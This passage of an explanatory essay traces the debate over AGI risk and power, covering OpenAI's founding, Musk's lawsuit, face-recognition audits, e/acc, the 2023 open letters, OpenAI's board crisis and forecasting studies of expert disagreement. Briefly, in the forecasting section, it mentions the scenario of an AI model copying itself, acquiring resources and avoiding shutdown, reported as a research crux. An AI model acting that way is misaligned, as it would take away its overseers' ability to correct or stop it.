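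Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that licensing would pay for building AGI and that OpenAI could refuse a licence that went against its mission. Even so, within sixteen months of its Charter, OpenAI depended on Microsoft, though it had been founded to keep AGI away from another technology giant.

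OpenAI has continued to raise the worry about power in its official statements. In its 2026 principles, it contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold decentralised power. Altman's remedy, according to Euronews (2026), is to give everyone access to AI. But access does not give people control, since hundreds of millions of them can use a model while one company decides what it will refuse, what it costs and when to withdraw it.

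### What the court decided

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. According to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he demanded $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of a 2025 restructuring. That restructuring had made OpenAI's for-profit arm a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) puts the damages he sought at $79 billion to $134 billion.

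On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue. The law allowed three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, and correctly pointed out that nobody had ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The emails, however, make him an awkward defender of the non-profit. SFist notes that an antitrust claim about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money remained open.

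### Anthropic, and the pattern

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, resigned late in 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five former colleagues founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Amodei has said that they expected larger models to keep becoming more capable, and had lost confidence that OpenAI's leaders would take safety seriously enough as they did. Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind, led a first funding round of $124 million. Anthropic reasoned that nobody could make the most capable models safe without having such models to study. OpenAI's Charter gives a similar reason for staying at the cutting edge.

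Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google with AGI. Sutskever and Brockman then found they didn't trust Musk with it, and the Amodeis came to doubt Altman. Musk started xAI in March 2023. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, after joining a failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. All of them thought AGI could give somebody dangerous power, and each responded by building a laboratory and helping to run it.

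This argument has some merit, because several competing laboratories are less likely to produce a dictator than a single laboratory is. But every new laboratory also makes a careless race more likely, which the Charter had warned against. The argument depended heavily on Altman's claim that nobody could stop AI, and the founders hardly discuss that claim again in the emails that are now public.

### Did the pessimists start the race?

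The essayist Ben Landau-Taylor thinks this record condemns the pessimists. In his polemic *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he argues that they told technology entrepreneurs superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired the companies they now want to restrain.

He points to DeepMind's early money from Thiel and Tallinn. In January 2015 Musk and Sutskever attended a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, and signed its open letter on AI safety. Within a year both had helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board. Anthropic later received $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose head was the second-largest donor to effective altruism until his arrest for fraud. From 2015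 AI companies also recruited at effective altruism conferences.

Other evidence supports his account of the founders. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) traces how Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early AI investments, and how conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress helped lead to OpenAI. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He was probably needling a critic, but the 2015 emails make the claim believable. Hostile writers on the left have reached a similar conclusion, for example in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024).

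However, fear of AGI did not produce the technology. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an annual image-recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Google bought their company within months, and Facebook opened a laboratory under Yann LeCun, who has always rejected the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In 2017 Google researchers trying to improve machine translation invented the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on.

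The pessimists also did not supply most of the money. Musk's donations and Open Philanthropy's grant together came to about $75 million, less than a tenth of Microsoft's first investment. Companies with data centres and large profits would have invested heavily in deep learning regardless of what the pessimists in Berkeley believed.

The pessimists most clearly influenced who decided to build AGI and when. People who took superintelligence seriously were more willing than most to bet that they could reach it through scale alone. OpenAI made that bet with GPT-3 in 2020, when Amodei led its research, while Google kept its chatbots largely out of public view. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to respond. Without the pessimists there would probably still have been a race, but it would have involved different companies and started later, though nobody can say how much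 later.

Landau-Taylor also treats two kinds of people as one. Yudkowsky taught that superintelligence was possible and that nobody should build it before knowing it was safe. Altman and Musk accepted the first claim and acted on it. Landau-Taylor replies that this was foreseeable. In 2013, he says, he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of Yudkowsky's institute, whether their publicity might speed up the research they feared. Both conceded that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. This is his own recollection of a private conversation. If it's accurate, their mistake was more about how ambitious people react to hearing that a machine could rule the world than about AI itself.

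### Measuring harm in products already on sale

While these laboratories were forming, another group of researchers studied AI that companies were already selling. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that software for finding faces in images often failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They collected 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by skin tone and sex, and compared the programs' errors for each combination.

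| Share of faces misclassified | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Random guessing would misclassify half of the darker-skinned women, and two of the three products had error rates closer to that than to zero. A customer who saw only Microsoft's overall accuracy of about 94% could not have known how its product performed for this group. The test measured how well the products identified sex from well-lit portraits. Police use the technology to match faces to names, which the test did not cover, so its results could not show how often police would arrest the wrong person.

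The companies responded quickly. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later in 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%, Face++'s to 4.1% and IBM's to 17.0%. Amazon's product, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. Publishing the first audit's results had evidently put pressure on the companies it named. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police.

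Other critics focused on who held the power to deploy AI at all. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google, founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. In its reports, the institute called for public agencies to stop using systems that outsiders couldn't examine, and for a ban on letting software that supposedly reads emotions influence important decisions about people's lives. Whittaker also helped lead employee protests at Google, including one against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google then chose not to renew the contract. Whereas OpenAI's founders had debated who would sit on the board of a company that might one day have AGI, AI Now wanted workers, regulators and the people affected to be able to refuse a system altogether.

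### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure

By 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team. She and her colleague Margaret Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper was about the ever-larger language models that Google and OpenAI were building.

They objected to the models' energy use, which they thought benefited wealthy users while it harmed the people most exposed to climate change. They also argued that a huge collection of text from the internet isn't a fair sample of humanity, because young men from rich countries write so much of it, and that nobody can properly document one that large. The title comes from their account of how the models work. A language model strings words together according to how they tend to occur in its training data, without any reference to meaning, so readers supply any meaning they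 find in the result. That makes fluent errors dangerous, and the paper gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

The paper's claim about meaning has held up less well than its other claims. Models descended from those it criticised now write working software and produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check, which is hard to reconcile with calling them parrots. Some philosophers still deny that this amounts to understanding. The paper's complaints about data, energy and accountability don't depend on whether the models understand.

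Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work, including some on making models more efficient. Gebru asked how the decision had been made and set conditions for staying. In December 2020 Google said it accepted her resignation, but she says Google fired her. More than 2,600 employees signed a protest. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. Whatever the paper's faults, the episode showed that a company building large language models could decide what its own experts published about the models' risks.

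A year later Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from foundations. Anthropic had raised more than thirty times as much in its first round. Training large models costs far more than writing papers, so the gap is little evidence of what donors cared about, but it does indicate that, of these two answers to concentrated power, investors were prepared to finance the new laboratory.

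### Effective accelerationism

The optimists gained a doctrine of their own in 2022, when a few pseudonymous writers on Twitter and the newsletter service Substack began to call themselves effective accelerationists. The name is a parody of effective altruism and also draws on the British philosopher Nick Land, who had described capitalism since the 1990s as a self-reinforcing process that will eventually leave humans behind. The best-known of them called himself Beff Jezos. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and founded a chip company called Extropic.

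*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), by Jezos and a co-author known as bayeslord, builds on the work of the physicist Jeremy England. He proposed that matter with a steady outside source of energy tends, under some conditions, to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. The changes that release the most heat are the hardest to reverse, so they accumulate. Jezos and bayeslord extend this idea from molecules to living things, markets and AI. They describe intelligence and capitalism as the universe's way of finding and using more energy, and conclude that people should help the process along and judge progress by how much energy civilisation commands. They say they have no special loyalty to biological life, and expect that intelligence will need non-biological bodies to reach the stars.

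Their political argument is that no central authority can steer a system this complex, and that trying to will slow it down or create tyranny. Markets adapt because many people try different things. This is a serious objection to some of the pessimists' proposals, and it doesn't depend on the thermodynamics. The argument is less reassuring about private power. The *Notes* say that whoever first controls such AI will have immense influence over the future, but offer only competition to restrain them.

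The physics doesn't support the moral conclusion. A forest fire is also good at turning stored energy into heat, but that is no reason to start one. Even if the universe did favour bigger and more energetic civilisations, people alive now could reasonably prefer a smaller one that included them. Yudkowsky had made a similar leap as a teenager, and gave it up once he thought about where a machine might steer the future. Effective accelerationists mostly answered that trying to steer the future was the mistake, and in 2023 Marc Andreessen took their case to a far larger audience.

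## 2023: open letters, a boardroom dispute and the first charges of distraction

By early 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and on 14 March OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-4. Until then the argument about AGI had mostly interested researchers, investors and the readers of a few blogs. Over the next eight months optimists, pessimists and present-harms critics tried to win over governments and the public, usually with open letters and manifestos.

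### The pause letter

The first open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March and became public six days later. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose it if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The letter also proposed longer-term measures, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm.

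Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by the next day, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had advised on the text and also signed. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the other signatories had no part in writing it.

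Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed from its ethics team in 2021, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute suggested measuring this by the computation used in a training run but didn't name a limit. The letter also gave no method for verifying the pause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing rogue data centres.

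No leading laboratory paused. Musk had founded xAI that same month, and the company released its first chatbot in November. He may still have signed in good faith, since the institute itself argued that companies would like to pause but felt unable to while their rivals continued, but the timing suggests that he gave up nothing by signing.

### "Dangerous to distract ourselves"

On 31 March Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major replied to the pause letter in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded. The letter said research had shown that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks, and the first work it cited was their own paper, "Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic Parrots" had argued almost the reverse, that people see understanding in language models where there is none.

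The four objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They named three: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to make products that profit a handful of firms, synthetic media was spreading, and power was concentrating "in the hands of a few people". That last phrase is close to the wording Sam Altman had drafted for OpenAI's announcement in 2015. The four also called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", a charge that applied to optimists as well as pessimists.

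Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, had already argued in the *New York Times* in 2016 that hand-wringing about superintelligence distracted people from the ways AI was worsening inequality. The 2023 statement had a far more prominent target, and it ended with a complaint that the companies building AI were "rapidly centralizing power".

The four were mostly right about the contents of the letter. It mentions propaganda, lost jobs and disruption to democracy, but chiefly as choices society still has to make, and it doesn't cover where companies get their data or how they treat the people who clean it. The institute responded the same day in its FAQ. It listed "the concentration of economic power" among the present harms of AI and said that working on these harms didn't exclude working on future ones.

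The statement gave less support to the claim about attention. The four were dismayed by the letter's favourable press coverage, but they didn't show that journalists or lawmakers had neglected anything else as a result. Researchers first tested that claim in experiments two years later.

Both groups wanted labels for synthetic media, and both said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make the big decisions. The four added that neither should academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for the people affected, such as migrants facing automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of chatbots. They also wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do. A six-month pause would achieve none of this, but a company could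 meet all these demands and then train a model far more powerful than GPT-4. Each side therefore had reason to think the other's remedy missed the main problem.

Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was one of the institute's major donors.

### Twenty-two words about extinction

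On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the year's second well-known text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The centre said it wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to show experts how many others shared their concern. It kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the details could still sign.

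Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not. Marian Croak, whom Google had put in charge of its responsible AI work after Gebru's departure, also signed.

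Unlike the pause letter, the statement called for no specific action. It contained no deadline, no proposal for a regulator and no request that the companies slow down, so their chief executives could sign it and keep developing AI. It also gave no probability of extinction and no explanation of how it might happen.

The statement did not even require signatories to believe in extinction. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed it, then wrote two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could wipe out humanity. He explained that he had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered risks "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". The headlines had surprised him, and he concluded, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements." His case does not show what the other 350 signatories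 believed, but it is a reason not to count everyone on the list as a pessimist.

Critics soon suggested that the companies' leaders had signed for publicity or in the hope of regulatory capture. They had some grounds for suspecting the latter, since two weeks before signing, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models, a rule OpenAI could afford to meet more easily than a start-up could. But he and Musk had been writing privately about dangerous AI since 2015, when they had nothing to sell, so their fear was probably sincere, even though it was also useful to them by 2023.

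Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued differently in a reply that Schneier quoted with approval. They thought that most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, more urgent risks deserved more weight, including the use of existing AI by "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations" to undermine people's freedom. This argument depends on the forecast, so someone who expected the advance within a few years could accept the reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion.

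### Andreessen answers

On 6 June, a week after the statement, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He said in an interview that he wrote it because "a hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023). In nearly 7,000 words, he argued that AI would improve almost everything people care about, and that fear of it was a moral panic like those about earlier inventions.

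Andreessen dismissed the danger of extinction on the grounds that AI is a technology like any other, "owned by people and controlled by people", which will not come to life and decide to kill anyone. This is a weak reply to Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*, which requires only a machine that pursues a goal competently. Andreessen also mostly treats the question of who will own and control AI as a matter for the market.

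Andreessen was sharper on the politics, where he borrowed an idea that economists use to explain Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they believed drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal liquor at a high price. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Andreessen gave these names to the people who sincerely fear AI and to those who take advantage of the fear. In his account, the Baptists made the moral case for regulation, and the bootleggers were chief executives who stood to profit if it protected them from start-ups and free software.

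This is another form of the distraction claim. Gebru and her colleagues thought talk of catastrophe protected AI companies from regulation, while Andreessen thought it would bring them regulation they could profit from. Both sides expected large companies to gain power. Andreessen also had a financial interest, because his firm invests in the start-ups that licensing would burden.

He wanted governments to let large companies and start-ups build as fast as they could, provided the large ones did not achieve regulatory capture (Guzman, 2023). He accepted that AI would "make it easier for bad people to do bad things" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, 2023). But he thought a ban was hopeless, because AI consists of mathematics and code and is much easier to obtain than plutonium.

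On 16 October Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He borrowed the term "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land and described markets and inventions as an upward spiral that never ends. He wanted to speed it up deliberately. He predicted that Earth could eventually hold 50 billion people or more, and that others would settle other planets. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder".

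Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end. A rough calculation shows how much the case for a pause depends on the second question. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI could eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, and a six-month pause would delay this by six months. Then 3 million more people would die because of the pause. In a world of about 8 billion people, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. Andreessen thought that chance was zero even without a pause. A more cautious optimist could say that nobody knows whether six months would lower it at all, and in 2023 the pause letter's supporters had no measurement to show that it would.

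Andreessen also made an argument about power in the manifesto. He wrote that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", and cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates. Even if that held for AI, a company could pass on nearly all the value of its product and still decide who may use it. The claim about markets is doubtful where a competitive model requires huge data centres. Few rivals can enter such a market, as Ilya Sutskever had warned Musk in 2017.

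Andreessen named regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels among the enemies of progress, according to another article in Fortune (2023). But he also listed "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" as parts of a campaign against technology, which would leave few people whose job is to watch for abuses. He was then about to appear as a star guest at a private AI forum held by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023).

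### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments and companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to him that called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data organised the letter, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American trade union federation.

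They objected to the summit's guest list as much as to its agenda. The summit was closed to most of the people whom AI affected, they wrote, and it concentrated on remote existential risks from systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules. They gave examples of present harm, such as algorithms firing workers and lenders profiling people by postcode. They also warned that a handful of large companies were gaining more power and influence. They wanted a much wider range of people to take part, but did not say what those people should demand or what governments should do if the warnings about advanced AI proved correct.

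The distraction claim was at its most concrete at the summit, because seats were limited, the event lasted two days, and Sunak had given a large share of both the seats and the time to the subject of extinction. But the signatories also got a good deal of attention. Their supporters held a parallel series of events called the AI Fringe. On the first day of the summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, said in a speech in London that when a faulty algorithm cancels an old man's health insurance, the threat is existential for him.

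### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four of the six board members made the decision without the other two, Altman and Greg Brockman. The four were Sutskever and three people who did not work for the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

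Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who was one of them, said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. OpenAI had three chief executives in three days. On 22 November it announced that Altman would return.

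Many journalists explained the dispute as a clash between the two camps. The University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'*, which first appeared in *The Scotsman* on the day of Altman's return, presents it this way. On this reading, cautious directors tried to stop Altman from moving too fast, and the boomers won. "Doomer" was already a common insult online. The dispute helped to pair it with "boomer" and gave newspapers a simple way to describe the whole debate.

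Some evidence supported this account. Toner and McCauley had links to effective altruism. A month before the dismissal, Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which it praised for holding back a chatbot. During the crisis she reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Sutskever had spent much of the year working on how to control superintelligence.

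Yet the people involved gave other reasons:

- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff the next day that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not the company's safety practices or finances.
- Emmett Shear, whom the board hired to replace Altman, said he had checked before accepting and that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. He was no boomer, having put his own p(doom) at between 5% and 50%.
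- Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years. The board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman hadn't told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures and had tried to push her off the board after her paper came out.
- Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.
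- A law firm that the new board hired reported in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, and not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary.

Most of these witnesses had a stake in how the dispute was understood. Toner and Sutskever were defending a decision that had failed, and the new directors had to steady the company. But people on opposite sides all described the dispute as a matter of trust. This involved safety in one respect, because directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them cannot supervise his safety work either, though that complaint would make sense even to someone who saw no chance of AI causing a catastrophe.

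The sides people took also don't match the two camps. Altman, Sutskever and Murati had all signed the statement on extinction in May. Murati supplied evidence against Altman and then supported his return. D'Angelo voted to dismiss him and stayed on the new board. Whatever the staff thought about the risks, they had a practical reason to want Altman back. They had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was in danger if he did not return.

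Formal power changed less than the drama suggested:

| | Until 17 November 2023 | After Altman's return | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of the non-profit, which controlled the company | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers, D'Angelo | The same three, Altman and three new directors |
| Microsoft | No seat | An observer without a vote | An observer without a vote |
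| Who could dismiss the chief executive | The board | The board | The board |

Altman's formal position was weaker when he came back, because he had lost his board seat and agreed to an investigation. But everyone now knew that if the directors used their legal right to dismiss him again, the staff could take their knowledge within days to Microsoft, which had the data centres and the money. OpenAI had designed its board to put the mission ahead of investors, and the design failed the first time the directors used it against the chief executive. Toner and McCauley concluded in 2024 that AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves under the pressure of profit, a view that does not depend on pessimism about AGI.

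The article in *The Scotsman* sided with neither camp. It held that AGI was not close and argued that companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft were keen to direct public attention towards hypothetical risks or benefits and away from actual harms. It gave no evidence about anyone's intentions. However, press reports that presented a struggle over control of a company as a quarrel between two philosophies made it harder to see how power was distributed inside the company, whether or not anyone planned that effect.

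### Three factions

A better map of the debate had appeared two months earlier. In September Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay about who was trying to influence policy and in what terms:

- Doomsayers talk about "safety" and the far future. Schneier and Sanders put Hinton and Bengio here, along with the technology billionaires who support them.
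- Reformers talk about "ethics" or "integrity". They want regulators to deal with biased policing, surveillance and the contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay.
- Warriors talk about "security" and competition, especially with China. Some have real concerns about defence, and others want money. The essay puts Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, in this group, because they supported rules against misuse by criminals and terrorists that would be expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

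The warriors are the essay's main contribution. Neither "boomer" nor "doomer" describes Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who warned lawmakers about China while investing in national security. Those labels also don't explain why large American companies asked for regulation at home but pleaded with European lawmakers to exempt their general-purpose models from the tightest rules. Schneier and Sanders look at who benefits from a policy, and both requests make sense on that basis. Altman's behaviour does too, since signing the extinction statement, seeking licences and releasing products quickly could all strengthen OpenAI.

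The essay's classification has its own faults. It discusses Altman and the investor Reid Hoffman in the same third group, although Altman asked for rules and Hoffman argued for accelerating AI. It omits Andreessen, whose June essay was already well known. The title implies that all three factions seek power in much the same way, but the reformers, with whom Schneier and Sanders openly side, mostly wanted the attention of regulators and had no data centres or billion-dollar funds to help them get it. Schneier had also signed the doomsayers' best-known statement, which shows how loosely public positions fit his categories.

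Schneier and Sanders warn readers not to let nightmare scenarios "strategically distract from more immediate concerns". A few paragraphs later they give the most obvious reply to that charge, that a civilisation is surely big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time. Both statements can be true if the distraction affects particular audiences, such as a prime minister planning a two-day summit, but the essay doesn't distinguish between audiences.

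It proposes legal limits on corporate power, compulsory openness during development, and a "public option", meaning AI that a public body develops as an alternative to commercial products. These remedies are aimed at companies of any faction. A public option would have mattered in November, when only a company could offer 770 people jobs and the computing power to continue their work.

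## 2022 to 2026: studies of why informed people disagree about the risk

By the end of 2023, each camp had an explanation of why the other was wrong. Andreessen attributed pessimism to naivety or self-interest. Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that Hinton thought the camps differed mostly in mood, and that he worried about extinction because he was "mildly depressed". Meanwhile, several groups of researchers were questioning optimists and pessimists, or analysing their public statements, to find out where their reasoning differed.

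### Months of discussion, little movement

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on AI or on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and tried to persuade one another along the way.

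After four months of argument, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The two groups' estimates were hardly closer than when they began.

It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust. The superforecasters had earned that title by forecasting questions that resolve within a year or two, and most of the AI experts had no forecasting record. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would advance. Participants who worried more about extinction had been no more or less accurate than the rest.

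In the spring of 2023, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, discussed the risk for eight weeks. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left the concerned group's estimate more than 150 times as high.

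The disagreement doesn't seem to have come mainly from misunderstanding. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass nearly everyone at intellectual work by 2100. When the institute asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the gap was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected slower change, with more time for people to respond. They also thought such an extraordinary claim needed stronger evidence than anyone had given them.

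### What a crux is worth

The institute also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. To see how to work out a crux's value, suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 50% chance that some dangerous ability will appear in AI models by 2030. She will raise her risk estimate to 30% if it appears and lower it to 10% if it doesn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and the chance of the ability appearing at 20%. He would move to 3% if it appeared and to 0.5% if it didn't. Each person's estimates are consistent only if today's equals the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is. For the sceptic, 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%.

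The question is worth 10 percentage points to the concerned forecaster, because either answer would move her estimate that far. To the sceptic it is worth only 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 points. Its value for settling their disagreement is the amount by which they can expect the gap between them to shrink. That gap is 19 points now. It would grow to 27 points if the ability appeared, since she would react to this alarming discovery much more strongly than he would, and shrink to 9.5 if it didn't. The average of their two probabilities for a yes is 35%, so the expected gap is 0.35 × 27 + 0.65 × 9.5, or about 15.6 points. Learning the answer should therefore close about 3.4 of the 19 points.

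The institute's own measures are more elaborate versions of the same idea. One of its most useful cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would report before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer would probably close only a small part of the gap, so optimists and pessimists could both follow the news closely for years and still disagree.

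### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for beliefs associated with worry about the risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements, drawn from objections that researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of these statements.

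| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
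| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

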